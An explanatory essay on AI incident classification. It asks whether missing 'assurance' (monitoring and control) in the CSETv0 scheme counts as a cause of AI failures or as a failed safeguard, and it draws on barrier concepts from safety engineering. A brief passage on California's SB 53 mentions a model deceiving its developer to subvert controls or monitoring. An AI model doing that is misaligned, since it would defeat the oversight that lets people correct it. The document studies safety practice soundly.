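# Whether missing assurance is a cause of AI failures or a failed barrier

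## Specification, robustness and assurance as categories of AI failure

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system harms people, property or the environment, or nearly does. Several organisations collect reports of these incidents so that developers can learn from them. One way to sort the incidents for comparison is by the kind of failure. In a specification failure, the system pursues something other than what its designer or operator intended. In a robustness failure, it malfunctions because of unusual, changed or hostile inputs or surroundings. In an assurance failure, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it is operating.

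Assurance fits less well in this list than specification and robustness do. A badly chosen goal can start an accident, and so can a sensor reading unlike anything in the system's training. An inattentive supervisor does harm only when something else goes wrong. It is therefore unclear whether missing assurance causes AI failures or only fails to prevent their consequences.

### Incident records and coding schemes

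McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, introduced the AI Incident Database, a public collection modeled on aviation's accident records and cybersecurity's vulnerability lists. Each incident has a number, under which editors file the reports they find. Incident 3, the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, had 18 reports when McGregor wrote, and people disagreed over how far technology or human conduct explained the crashes. An incident record thus consists of published accounts, mostly from the press, and need not include an investigator's finding.

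Collections of AI incidents differ in what they include. The editors' guide of the AI Incident Database defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that implicates an AI system. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses the word only for events with actual harm. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" also rests mainly on actual harm. A near miss is often an event in which a safeguard worked, so a collection that excludes near misses will consist largely of events in which safeguards failed or were absent.

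Coding means assigning incidents to categories by written rules. A coding scheme, which the database's editors call a taxonomy, is a set of fields, each with a definition and often a short list of permitted values. Annotators read the reports and fill in the fields. Every report in the database includes facts such as its date and source. McGregor distinguished these facts from "subjective taxonomic classification", which different groups may add in their own versions. By 2024 the database held more than 750 incidents. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reported in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that 214 of these had been coded under one prominent scheme and 188 under another. Two years later, Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody had applied any scheme to the whole collection.

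Annotators also disagree with one another. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions and worked examples reduce the disagreement but don't eliminate it. They add that any field about causes is difficult to fill in, because calling an AI system the cause of a harm means claiming that the harm would not have occurred if the system had behaved differently, and the evidence to settle that claim may not exist.

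### Three areas of research

The three categories began as a way to organise research, not to classify accidents. In September 2018 Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, opened a new blog with a post titled *Building safe artificial intelligence*. The post, as quoted in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018), discussed "three areas of technical AI safety", which the team thought broad enough to serve as "a useful categorisation for ongoing and future research".

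Analytics India Magazine's *DeepMind Research Shows How To Build Safe AI Systems* describes the scheme more fully. Specification means stating what one wants. The DeepMind team distinguished the ideal specification (the designer's wishes), the design specification (the blueprint engineers build from) and the revealed specification (what the finished system does). Problems arise from gaps between these three. Robustness means keeping a system within safe limits when conditions disturb it. The disturbances include distributional shift, where the data in use differ from the training data, and adversarial inputs, which are crafted to fool the system. Researchers can try to prevent the resulting failures or help the system recover from them.

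Assurance has two parts, monitoring and enforcing. Monitoring covers methods for inspecting systems to analyse and predict their behaviour, including interpretability, the study of how a system reaches its decisions. Enforcing covers mechanisms for controlling and restricting that behaviour, including interruptibility, the ability to switch the system off safely.

Specification, robustness and assurance work well enough as categories of research, where overlap does no harm. A team that builds a better off-switch is doing assurance research, whatever fault might later lead someone to use it. But the first two categories concern how the system behaves, while assurance concerns what people can do about that behaviour.

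*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, had earlier divided the field into four areas: verification, validity, security and control. It summed up control in a question: "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" The question presupposes a fault, which control is meant to correct.

### From areas of research to types of failure

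The vocabulary began to shift within two years, when *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) restated the DeepMind areas as specification, robustness and assurance "problems". Its example is a robotic vacuum cleaner. If rewarded for collecting dirt, the robot may puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt for ever, which is a specification problem. It may break a vase because its training included no fragile objects, which is a robustness problem. The assurance problem is whether people can interpret the robot's control policy and turn it off safely. The paper describes no mishap for this one, and a robot that nobody can switch off may still clean the floor perfectly for years.

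The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, brought the three terms to policymakers. Its overview *Key Concepts in AI Safety* grouped "problems in AI safety" under them and defined assurance narrowly as establishing that human operators can easily analyse and understand the system. This definition no longer included control. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) drew on CSET's account and treated assurance as analogous to interpretability.

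Arnold and Toner's *AI Accidents* (2021), the CSET brief that matters most here, made control part of assurance again. It credited the DeepMind team with the framework and turned its areas into "failures of" robustness, specification and assurance. In a failure of robustness, abnormal or unexpected inputs cause the system to malfunction. In a failure of specification, the system is trying to achieve something subtly different from what its designer or operator intended. In a failure of assurance, "the system cannot be adequately monitored or controlled during operation."

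The discussion of assurance covers more than the definition does. Engineers cannot test a modern AI system exhaustively, because it has too many possible states, and they often cannot tell why it acts as it does. Poor interfaces hide its workings from the people supposed to watch it. Operators who have seen a system succeed many times stop watching closely, or notice something odd and ignore it. Some systems act too fast for anyone to intervene.

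Arnold and Toner's category of assurance failures includes both safeguards that could never have worked and safeguards that somebody neglected to use. If a system acts in microseconds, no human could have intervened, and the word "cannot" in the definition is accurate. The ambulance dispatchers in one of the brief's invented scenarios could have intervened, but they trusted the machine despite seeing it behave oddly.

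### The field in the AI Incident Database

CSET's annotators coded incidents for the AI Incident Database under a scheme called CSETv0. Two annotators classified each incident independently, and others then reviewed their work. Most of the scheme covers circumstances and consequences, such as the severity of the harm, the system's developer and sector, and whether the event was a near miss. One field covers causes. It is listed on the database's *CSETv0* page as "Causative factors within AI system", and annotators could choose among specification, robustness, assurance and "unknown/unclear".

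The instruction is to indicate "which, if any," of the types of AI failure "describe the incident". That permits several values for one incident, and the published counts show that annotators used the permission. The definitions of the values deserve a close reading, because they do not all make the same sort of claim:

| Value | Definition in CSETv0, in short | What the annotator has to establish |
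|---|---|---|
| Specification | The system's behaviour did not align with the true intentions of its designer or operator | A mismatch between behaviour and intention |
| Robustness | The system operated unsafely because of its environment or inputs | A causal link from surroundings or inputs to unsafe operation |
| Assurance | The system could not be adequately monitored or controlled during operation | A limit on what people could do |

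Only the robustness definition contains the word "because". An annotator can classify an incident as an assurance failure without showing that monitoring would have changed anything. If a translation program produces an insulting phrase and no employee is reviewing its output, the incident meets the assurance definition whether or not a reviewer would have caught the phrase. Because of the field's name, the finding is still recorded as a causative factor.

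Readers have treated the CSET categories as causes, as their name suggests. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, described the CSET scheme as containing a limited set of high-level "causative factors (e.g. robustness failure)". They found it too broad for technical work and proposed a scheme with more specific causes, such as concept drift, where the relation that a model has learned between inputs and outputs changes after training. They recorded an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident in their first 41 incidents. An incident can therefore properly have several causes, and a second code on a record is not by itself a mistake. Assurance is a problem because it may not be the same kind of thing as specification and robustness.

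The database field differs from the DeepMind post in two ways. First, the post used assurance to mean monitoring and enforcing, which developers do, whereas the field treats the absence or insufficiency of these activities as a failure. This change is not unique to CSET. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers on AI safety and built on the DeepMind categories to sort the risks that the papers address. Its eight risk types include "lack of monitoring" and "lack of control enforcement". A primary concern under lack of control enforcement is agents whose goals do not match human preferences, which is a specification problem in the DeepMind scheme. Once the lack of a remedy counts as a source of risk, the faults that the remedy was meant to address are easily classified under it.

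DeepMind itself kept to the original arrangement. In an April 2025 post, it presented monitoring and computer security measures as ways to mitigate harm if its systems pursued misaligned goals (Google DeepMind, 2025). Monitoring is still an activity there, and it responds to a fault, the misaligned goal.

The other change is that CSETv0 puts assurance "within" the AI system. This is right for some cases, since an opaque model, an interface that hides warnings and a control loop without a stop command are all part of what the developer built. But a safety driver who looks away, or a company that assigns nobody to read the alerts, is outside the system. CSETv0 itself separates the human from the system in its "Level of autonomy" field, where annotators record whether a human oversees the system's actions, yet it allows them to attribute that human's lapse to the system in another field.

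### The older meaning of assurance

Engineers used the word "assurance" long before AI researchers adopted it, and they meant something different by it. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) set out the principles of what they call classical assurance, for computer-based systems that pose significant risks. Assurance in this tradition is justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably, based on evidence such as test results, design analyses and mathematical proofs. Engineers justify this confidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a given system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that testing alone is insufficient. Arnold and Toner offer one reason, observing that checking a sample of decisions may show acceptable behaviour on average but reveals little about extreme cases.

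This kind of assurance comes in degrees, and engineers seek it mostly before a system goes into service. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) treats methods from AI safety as one contribution to it, useful but not sufficient. A system can have assurance in one sense and not the other. A railway signalling system may have an excellent safety case while its controller is asleep, and a prototype may have no safety case while three engineers watch it, ready to switch it off. The two senses are also connected, since a safety case may assume human supervision. If the supervisor then stops watching, the system is unmonitored and its safety case rests on a false assumption.

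*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of AI safety research priorities planned by Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, avoids the confusion by giving the activities different names. It places verification, which means assessing whether a system works as specified, under the development of trustworthy systems, and it places monitoring and intervention under control. CSET's brief does not separate them. Its discussion of assurance opens with the need to be sure that systems are safe, which is the engineers' concern, but its definition covers only monitoring and control in operation.

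From here on, "assurance failure" has only its incident-coding meaning, which is that people could not adequately monitor or control the system during operation. A weak safety case or a skipped test does not count as an assurance failure, though it may help explain why a fault reached the public.

### Cause, failed barrier or attribute

Suppose a delivery robot fails to recognise a glass door, drives through it and injures a person on the other side. A remote operator was supposed to watch the camera feed and stop the robot, but was looking at another screen. The failure to recognise the door is the initiating fault, the defect or event that starts the sequence leading to harm. The operator is a safeguard, which is anything meant to stop a fault from becoming harm. An annotator using the CSETv0 definitions could reasonably tick both robustness and assurance, but it is unclear whether the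 assurance tick would record a cause of the injury or a failed safeguard.

It may mean that the operator's inattention was a cause of the injury in the same sense as the robot's error was. If the operator had been watching, the person might not have been hurt, and people do blame lifeguards and night watchmen for what happens when they aren't looking. On this reading, assurance belongs in a list of causes, and an incident with two ticks had two causes.

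Safety engineers would more naturally call the operator a barrier, roughly a planned means of preventing or limiting an accident, and would say that the barrier failed. The accident then has one initiating fault and one failed barrier. Both belong in the record, but in different fields, because a count that combines them doesn't measure any one thing.

Alternatively, assurance may be an attribute of every incident, like its date or severity. The annotator would then record how well people could monitor and control the system in each event, regardless of what caused it or whether better supervision would have helped. An event in which the operator stopped a robot a metre short of the door would also get a rating, in this case a good one.

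## How one incident comes to be counted twice

The delivery robot injures someone only if it misses the glass door and its remote operator misses the mistake. Many systems have further safeguards, such as a bumper that cuts the motor on contact, and harm follows only if the fault gets past every safeguard in its path. The frequency of harm is therefore a product:

harm frequency = fault frequency × P(safeguard 1 fails, given the fault) × P(safeguard 2 fails, given the fault and the failure of safeguard 1) × …

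The probability that each safeguard fails depends on what has already gone wrong, because the same circumstances can defeat several safeguards at once. For example, fog that hides an obstacle from a camera also hides it from a lookout. In such cases, multiplying the safeguards' ordinary failure rates as if the failures were independent underestimates the number of accidents.

Suppose a fleet of these robots misjudges an obstacle 1,000 times a year. The operators miss one error in ten, and the bumper fails in one in five of the cases they miss. The result is 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 20 injuries a year. Someone who collects the injury reports will find that an operator and a bumper failed in all 20. If the company retrains its operators so that they miss only one error in a hundred, injuries fall to two a year, but the share of reports with a failed operator is still 100%.

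In a database of harmful events, "a safeguard did not stop it" is true of nearly every entry. A code that applies to every entry carries no information, because an observation with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, which is zero when p is 1. Such a code cannot distinguish well-guarded systems from badly guarded ones or help explain why some incidents were worse than others.

Under CSETv0, annotators judge whether people could adequately monitor or control the system, not whether a safeguard failed to stop the harm. The word "adequately" makes the two questions easy to confuse. Because the robot injured somebody, an annotator may infer that the operator's monitoring was inadequate and mark the incident as a failure of assurance as well as robustness. Double counting begins when a reader adds up these labels across many incidents and treats the totals as counts of separate failures.

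### CSET's fictional accidents

Arnold and Toner illustrated their three types of failure with twelve invented accidents: six of robustness, three of specification and three of assurance. All three assurance accidents begin with some other fault, and at least two of the robustness accidents include people who might have prevented the harm.

| Scenario | CSET's category | What went wrong first | Who might have stopped it |
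|---|---|---|---|
| Tanker | Assurance | In fog, the vision system gives no alarm for half-submerged debris | A lookout, a precaution that captains had started to skip |
| Ambulance routing | Assurance | At the turn of the year, the software begins sending calls from all over New York to a few hospitals in Queens | Dispatchers, who noticed the pattern and left it alone |
| Autopilot | Assurance | Faulty wiring upsets the heading indicator and the autopilot banks hard | The pilots, whose pull on the control wheel the software weakened |
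| Chemical plant | Robustness | A windstorm disrupts the sensors and the control system goes on reading "safe" | Plant operators, who left the exhaust vents open |
| Targeting system | Robustness | Insurgents paint school buses with graphics that the software takes for enemy vehicles | Air Force analysts, who ordered the strikes |

The autopilot accident fits the brief's definition of a robustness failure, since an abnormal input made the system malfunction. The faults in the tanker and ambulance stories are harder to classify because the brief doesn't explain them, but the harm in both stories depended on them, since the same inattention had been harmless until the software went wrong. Captains had sailed without a lookout before, and the dispatchers had let odd decisions stand. One dispatcher recalled that those decisions "always turned out to be genius".

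It is hard to find a principle that puts the tanker under assurance and the chemical plant under robustness. In both cases, people come to trust a system because it has performed well for a long time. Bad conditions then cause it to give a false all-clear, so the tanker's captain holds his course and the plant's operators leave the vents open.

An annotator determined to add assurance could find grounds to do so in most of the other scenarios too. The missile defence system fires its interceptors without waiting for a human decision, and the power company's software shuts down several plants in the few seconds before anyone can correct a data error. Arnold and Toner themselves treat decisions too fast for human intervention as an assurance problem. In one of the specification scenarios, the software strains the company's turbines through more than four weeks of a heat wave, and nobody intervenes.

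Arnold and Toner wrote only that a failure "often fits into one of the following categories". Each story in their brief illustrates one point and may leave the others aside. Annotators, however, must decide about every category for every incident, and the stories contain no rule for when a failure to intervene deserves its own code.

### Ten invented incidents

Suppose three teams of annotators code the same reports of ten harmful incidents. Six incidents began with a specification failure and four with a robustness failure, and in each, someone could have intervened but didn't. The first team never adds an assurance code to an incident that already has a code, the second adds one in the three cases where the failure to intervene seems glaring, and the third always adds one.

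| Assurance added | Specification | Robustness | Assurance | All labels | Assurance as a share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 0% |
| In three cases | 6 | 4 | 3 | 13 | 23% |
| Always | 6 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 50% |

Specification's share of the labels falls from 60% to 46% to 30%, although the number of specification failures stays the same. Half the labels in the last row are for monitoring and control, because someone failed to catch each of the ten faults. A funder who saw only that row might wrongly conclude that half of all AI failures are failures of monitoring and control.

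Coding missing assurance on only some incident records may mislead readers more than coding it on all of them. If it appears on every record, readers will soon notice that it doesn't distinguish one incident from another. A figure of 23% depends on how glaring a lapse must be before annotators code it, yet it looks like a finding. A team that lowered its threshold from one year to the next would report a rise in assurance failures that had not happened.

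Some researchers allow only one code per incident. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 AI incidents involving children, assigns each a single primary failure mode and lists this as a limitation. Under this rule no incident is counted twice, but the annotator must choose between coding the fault and coding the safeguard. If the three glaring lapses in the invented set all occurred in robustness incidents, and the annotator codes all three as assurance, the totals become six, one and three. Robustness failures then seem almost to have disappeared, and the record no longer contains the faults that started those three incidents.

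### The counts in CSETv0

CSET's annotators could give an incident more than one code. The AI Incident Database lists 45 incidents under specification, 35 under robustness, 16 under assurance and 22 under "unknown/unclear", for a total of 118 labels. These labels almost certainly cover 100 incidents, because four other fields that allow only one value per incident each add up to 100. The intent field, for example, has 72 accidents, 24 unclear cases and 4 cases in which the system acted as someone responsible for it expected.

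If "unknown/unclear" excludes the other codes, as its meaning suggests, then at most 78 incidents have a known type of failure. The three substantive codes account for 96 labels, so at least 18 labels are additional labels on incidents that already have one. The number could be higher because the instructions also allow annotators to choose no code, and each incident left blank leaves fewer incidents to share the 96 labels.

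It would be tempting to match the 18 surplus labels with the 16 for assurance and conclude that assurance nearly always came on top of something else. The totals don't support this. Two quite different sets of records produce them:

| Codes on the incident | If assurance always stands alone | If assurance is always added to another code |
|---|---|---|
| Specification only | 27 | 33 |
| Robustness only | 17 | 27 |
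| Assurance only | 16 | 0 |
| Specification and robustness | 18 | 2 |
| Specification and assurance | 0 | 10 |
| Robustness and assurance | 0 | 6 |
| **Incidents** | **78** | **78** |

Both columns give 45 labels for specification, 35 for robustness and 16 for assurance. The assurance labels are all on incidents that also have another label in the right-hand column, but none are in the left-hand column. The only overlap that can be inferred from the totals is between specification and robustness, which together have 80 labels for at most 78 incidents, so at least two incidents must have both.

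One such incident is Incident 20, a collection of crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot. Longterm Wiki's *fatal 2018 Uber self-driving car accident in Arizona* contains a copy of the database's record for it, despite the title. The annotators coded the incident as specification and robustness. They also rated the system's autonomy as medium, which in CSETv0 means that a human oversees the system. The human overseers did not prevent these crashes, yet the annotators did not add assurance. On the incident's own page, the field had the heading "Problem Nature", which, unlike "Causative factors", does not imply that the codes are causes.

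The two codes on Incident 20 also point to a weakness in the specification category. No designer intends a crash, so almost any accident could count as a mismatch between behaviour and intention, even if the system had the right goal and misread the road. An annotator can therefore infer a specification code, like an assurance code, from the harm alone. The narrower definition, in which the system pursues something other than what people intended, avoids this problem because misreading the road does not mean pursuing a different goal.

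Other evidence also suggests that CSET's annotators used the assurance code sparingly. They recorded 41 incidents in which harm definitely occurred. If they had applied the code whenever the people in charge failed to prevent harm, they would have used it for at least 41 incidents, but they used it for 16. They also found 31 incidents in which no human took part in carrying out the system's actions, and some of those could have met the definition on a broad reading. The annotators evidently applied some threshold that isn't in the written definition, so the totals don't show whether the 16 incidents were those with the worst supervision, those with no other plausible code, or those whose reports happened to focus on a supervisor.

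Even without knowing how the codes overlap, a reader has to choose which total to divide the 16 assurance incidents by. Assurance applies to 16% of all incidents and to 21% of the 78 incidents that can have a known type of failure, and it makes up 17% of the 96 substantive labels. All three percentages are correct, but only the 17% treats labels as if they were failures. The 16% and the 21% remain meaningful when codes overlap, though adding either to the corresponding figures for specification and robustness won't necessarily give 100%.

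Counting how often each combination of codes occurs in the database's raw data would give exact figures for the overlaps, replacing the bounds above. McGregor (2021), in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, announced that CSET had applied its scheme to every incident then in the database and offered a weekly snapshot of the complete database for download. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* no longer includes CSETv0 and now shows a later CSET scheme and two others, but the page for the 2018 Uber crash, *Incident 4*, still names CSETv0 among the schemes applied to it.

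Even with a tally, it would be unclear what counts as one incident. Incident 20 covers several unrelated crashes under one number, so its two codes may apply to different crashes rather than overlap in one. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that the database occasionally uses one title for a cluster of events that the press covered as a single story, and that the OECD's monitor tends to pick up composite narratives as well as discrete incidents. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* warns that the three repositories it draws on may also record related events separately. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a failure that recurs should count as one incident or many.

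### Incidents that do not fit the premise

The argument so far assumes that harm occurs only when a fault occurs and every safeguard in its path fails. Real collections contain several kinds of incident that don't fit this assumption.

Near misses are the clearest exception. CSET's annotators recorded 15 near misses, 41 incidents with harm and 44 unclear cases. In a near miss, a safeguard may have worked, or the people at risk may have been lucky. If the robot breaks the glass and nobody is standing behind it, the operator failed just as badly as on the day of the injury. The CSETv0 field records only whether harm occurred or nearly occurred, so it does not show whether a safeguard or luck prevented the harm.

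Some safeguards reduce harm without preventing it. A bumper that slows the robot may turn a broken leg into a bruise. The event is still a harmful incident that no safeguard stopped, but the bumper did not fail. AI Incident Database's *Incident 30* describes a similar case in a factory. Tesla's robots performed so poorly that production of the Model 3 fell 500 cars a week short of its target of 2,500, and the company kept the shortfall from being larger by borrowing workers from Panasonic to assemble batteries by hand. To represent such cases, the formula would need to give the frequency of each degree of harm, with separate probabilities for a safeguard that stops the sequence and one that reduces the harm.

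CSETv0's severity ratings cannot fill this gap, because they combine actual and potential harm. A "severe" incident is one in which a small number of people were gravely injured or killed, or almost were. A deadly crash and one that a supervisor averted at the last second may get the same rating. Forty-six incidents are rated "negligible", and the total does not show how many would have been worse without a safeguard.

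A system can also cause harm by doing exactly what someone wants. McGregor (2026) recalled in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* that "accidents, failures, malfunctions" had been rejected as names for the database's contents because they did not cover intended harms. If a fraudster clones a voice to deceive a bank, the software works as he intends and is fully under his control. The sequence begins with his decision, and the safeguards are the bank's checks and any restrictions the software's developer imposed. An annotator who chooses assurance because the developer couldn't control the misuse may be adding the incident's only code, in which case the incident isn't counted twice.

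How common such cases are depends heavily on the definition. CSET's annotators found that the system acted more or less as someone responsible for it expected in 4 of 100 incidents. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident overview* reports that about half of all incidents in the database were "intentionally caused", based on a language model's labels. The two figures cover different periods of the collection, and CSET's question is about the people responsible for the system, who need not include a fraudster. If the MIT figure is even roughly right, a scheme built around faults and safeguards fits a much smaller share of the current collection than of the first hundred incidents.

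Finally, there may have been no safeguard to fail. An online service might publish machine translations without any plan for someone to check them. The formula then has no safeguard terms, and harm occurs as often as the fault does. "No safeguard stopped it" is true of this service only because it had none. If annotators read the code broadly enough to include missing safeguards, it applies to practically every harmful incident and does not help distinguish between them. A code limited to safeguards that were in place and did not work would be informative because it would apply to only some harmful incidents. The CSETv0 definition covers both missing and failed safeguards, which is one reason why remedies for double counting have to change the fields as well as the arithmetic.

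### What near misses add

A database that records only injuries can't show how well safeguards work, even if it has a well-defined code for failed safeguards. The first company's robots made 1,000 errors and injured 20 people. A second company's delivery robots might make just 25 errors a year, of which operators and bumpers stop five and the other 20 injure people. The two companies would have identical entries in the database, although the first company's safeguards let through 2% of errors and the second's let through 80%. To show the difference, the database would also need to include the errors that safeguards stopped, 980 at the first company and five at the second.

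*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) also models the probability of a failure separately from the probability that a failure leads to harm. To measure each one, it calls for either tests with known error rates before deployment or operating data that include failures caught before the system acted on them. It considers the private audit records of companies that use AI the most direct source, because public incident databases over-represent highly visible events.

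The CSETv0 figures show how little a public collection can reveal about how often safeguards fail. Of the 56 incidents with a clear outcome, 41 (73%) involved harm, but the 44 unclear incidents could put the harmful share of all 100 anywhere from 41% to 85%. Unreported events could change the share much more. If the press reported every harmful failure but only one near miss in a hundred, the 15 recorded near misses would stand for 1,500, and harm would have followed fewer than 3% of the failures. Nobody knows the true reporting rate, so the records can't establish how well safeguards work.

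The same caution applies to trends. Hoffmann, in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, writes that incidents have surged because of wider AI deployment and suggests that current approaches to preventing harm may be falling short. That may be true, but the surge is weak evidence for it. If companies deploy ten times as many systems, and the systems err and the safeguards fail at the same rates as before, the formula gives ten times as much harm. Showing that prevention had got worse would require knowing how many faults occurred and how many of them were caught by people or other safeguards.

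Other industries collect this information. Aviation has a confidential system for reporting events that did not end in an accident, and Sidhu and colleagues observe that mature high-risk fields monitor near misses as a formal part of detecting danger. They found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. California's SB 53 does require developers of the most advanced models to report certain events even if they caused no harm. These include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act has adopted the same definition. Such reports would describe a threat to a safeguard before anyone was hurt, but they would cover only a few developers and only the gravest risks.

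Companies' operating records can already support more informative measurements. Yan and colleagues (2025), cited by Sidhu and colleagues, studied incidents in cloud services that run generative AI and found that people, rather than automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of them. A safeguard's performance varies across these records because the monitors caught some incidents and missed others.

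## What safety engineers mean by a barrier

Engineers in the nuclear, oil and chemical industries have designed and measured safeguards for decades. They often call a safeguard a "barrier", but they have never fully agreed on what the word covers. Sklet (2006), in *Safety barriers*, surveyed the literature with Norway's offshore oil industry in mind and found no common definition. Norway's regulator required companies to have barriers but had not clearly defined them. Sklet therefore proposed his own definitions. Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Barriers Involved in the Safety Management Systems*, reviewed 113 articles and found that his was the most cited.

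### Energy and sequences of events

The concept of a barrier is closely tied to the energy model of accidents, which the psychologist James Gibson pioneered in 1961 and the physician William Haddon developed further. In this model, people are injured when energy reaches the body in an amount or at a rate it can't withstand. The energy may be kinetic, thermal, chemical, electrical or radioactive. Runyan and Baker write in *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage* that Haddon compared injury to infection, in which an agent passes to a host. The model has three parts: a hazard (the source of the energy), a victim, and a barrier that keeps them apart.

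Haddon listed ten strategies for preventing injuries. The first is to avoid building up energy that could cause injury at all, which for some dangerous products means not making them. Another is to put a material barrier between the hazard and whatever needs protection.

The energy model fits a delivery robot, which is a heavy moving object. When a program publishes an insulting translation or wrongly denies someone a benefit, no dangerous energy reaches the victim, so the model doesn't fit.

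Process models can handle these cases. They divide an accident into phases, and a barrier is something that stops one phase from leading to the next. In the version Sklet uses, a system passes from normal operation to a lack of control, then to a loss of control, and finally to the exposure of the victim. Barriers can prevent the first of these transitions, control the second or mitigate the effects of the third. For a translation service, the phases might be the model producing an insulting phrase, the service publishing it and someone reading it. A reviewer who checks phrases before publication is a barrier between the first phase and the second.

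Whether a barrier prevents an event or protects people from its consequences depends on which event the analyst starts from. Sklet's example is a system that shuts down an industrial process when the pressure gets too high. The shutdown prevents the initiating event if that event is a gas release, but if it is the excess pressure, the shutdown comes afterwards and limits the consequences. Similarly, the translation reviewer prevents a bad publication but comes too late to prevent the model's error. An annotator can't say whether a safeguard comes before or after the initiating fault without first deciding what that fault was.

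### Reason's layers

Reason (2000), in *Human error*, gave the best-known picture of how several barriers work together. He compared a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, except that the holes keep opening, closing and moving. Some layers are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, while others rely on people or procedures. A hole in one layer usually does no harm, because an accident typically requires the holes in many layers to line up for a moment.

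Reason attributed the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are the slips, lapses and rule violations of people in direct contact with the system, and their effect is usually brief. Latent conditions come from decisions by designers, builders, procedure writers and managers, and may lie dormant for years. Some make errors more likely by leaving staff tired or short of time, and others create lasting weaknesses in the defences, such as alarms that nobody trusts. A remote operator who looks at the wrong screen commits an active failure. A company's decision to give each operator too many robots to watch is a latent condition.

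Reason's distinction between active failures and latent conditions separates recent acts at the scene from older decisions made elsewhere. It differs from the distinction between an initiating fault and a failed safeguard, because active failures and latent conditions can each cause either one. At Chernobyl, Reason writes, the operators switched off one safety system after another and so created the immediate trigger for the explosion. Their active failures both removed the safeguards and started the accident. Similarly, a designer's decision may create a latent condition by giving an AI system the wrong goal or its supervisor an unreadable screen. Reason also holds that nearly all adverse events involve both active failures and latent conditions, so counting incidents with latent conditions would be about as uninformative as counting incidents in which a safeguard failed.

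Reason thought the important question after an accident is how and why the defences failed, rather than who blundered. That is advice about where to look for lessons, and it doesn't imply that the failed defences started the accident.

### The bow-tie diagram

A bow-tie diagram shows where an accident starts and where each barrier stands. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an American industry body, explains the method in its book *Bow Ties in Risk Management*. The "top event", the moment when people lose control of the hazard, is in the middle. Lines run to it from the threats on the left that could cause it, and from it to the possible consequences on the right. *ARAMIS project* (De Dianous and Fiévez, 2006) describes the diagram as a fault tree, which traces an event back to its causes, joined to an event tree, which traces it forward to its outcomes.

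Prevention barriers are on the left-hand lines and mitigation barriers on the right-hand ones. CCPS requires that a prevention barrier be able to stop a threat completely on its own. A mitigation barrier may merely reduce the harm, like a bumper that slows a robot before it hits someone.

In a bow-tie for the delivery robot, the top event might be that the robot drives at an obstacle it has not recognised. Glass, low sun and a dirty lens would be threats on the left. A sonar sensor that halts the robot near any surface, whatever the camera shows, would be a barrier on the same side. The remote operator and the bumper would be barriers on the right, followed by the consequences, broken glass and injuries.

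The diagram can also show what weakens a barrier, which CCPS calls a degradation factor. A measure against a degradation factor is called a degradation control. If the operator's fatigue is a degradation factor, a limit on shift length is a degradation control. Both belong on a side line that leads to the barrier, not on the main path from threat to consequence. The unrecognised door, the inattentive operator and the long shift occupy three different places in the diagram, although a press report may mention them in one sentence.

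ARAMIS, a European project on assessing risk at industrial sites, attached numbers to these diagrams. Each barrier has a level of confidence, LC, which reflects how reliably it works when needed. A barrier that prevents or controls an event changes its frequency as follows:

frequency after the barrier = frequency before the barrier × 10^(−LC)

De Dianous and Fiévez illustrate this with a hypothetical pipe that carries toxic gas in a populated area. An operator opens the wrong valve about once in ten years, and the consequences are severe enough to require barriers with a combined level of 3. Training and procedures have a level of 1, and so does an automatic shutdown system, for a total of 2. Adding a second shut-off valve raises the shutdown system to level 2 and the total to the required 3. By the formula, an uncontrolled release would happen about once in 1,000 years with the original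 barriers and once in 10,000 with the improved ones.

In *Safety-barrier diagrams for documenting safety of hydrogen applications*, Duijm and Markert express the logic of a single barrier as an AND gate. The unwanted condition on the far side occurs if something makes a demand on the barrier and the barrier fails. An AND gate treats its two inputs alike, so logic alone doesn't make the demand more of a cause than the failure. The difference comes from the order of events. The barrier's failure doesn't create the demand that activates it; for example, the operator's inattention didn't make the robot drive at the glass.

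### Sklet's definitions

Sklet's definition of a safety barrier is broad. A barrier can be any means, physical or not, that people have "planned to prevent, control, or mitigate" accidents and other undesired events. To prevent is to make a hazardous event less likely, to control is to limit its extent or duration, and to mitigate is to reduce its effects. He defines several related terms as well:

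| Term | Sklet's meaning, in short | Example from the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | What the barrier is meant to do, preferably expressed as a verb and a noun | "Stop robot" |
| Barrier system | What people have designed and installed to perform the function | The camera feed, the operator, the radio link and the brakes |
| Barrier element | A part of the system that cannot perform the function alone | The camera feed |
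| Risk-influencing factor | Something that affects the barrier's performance and has at most an indirect effect on the accident | The operator's training |

A barrier system may contain spare elements. If a plant has three gas detectors and needs signals from only two, one can break and the system will still work.

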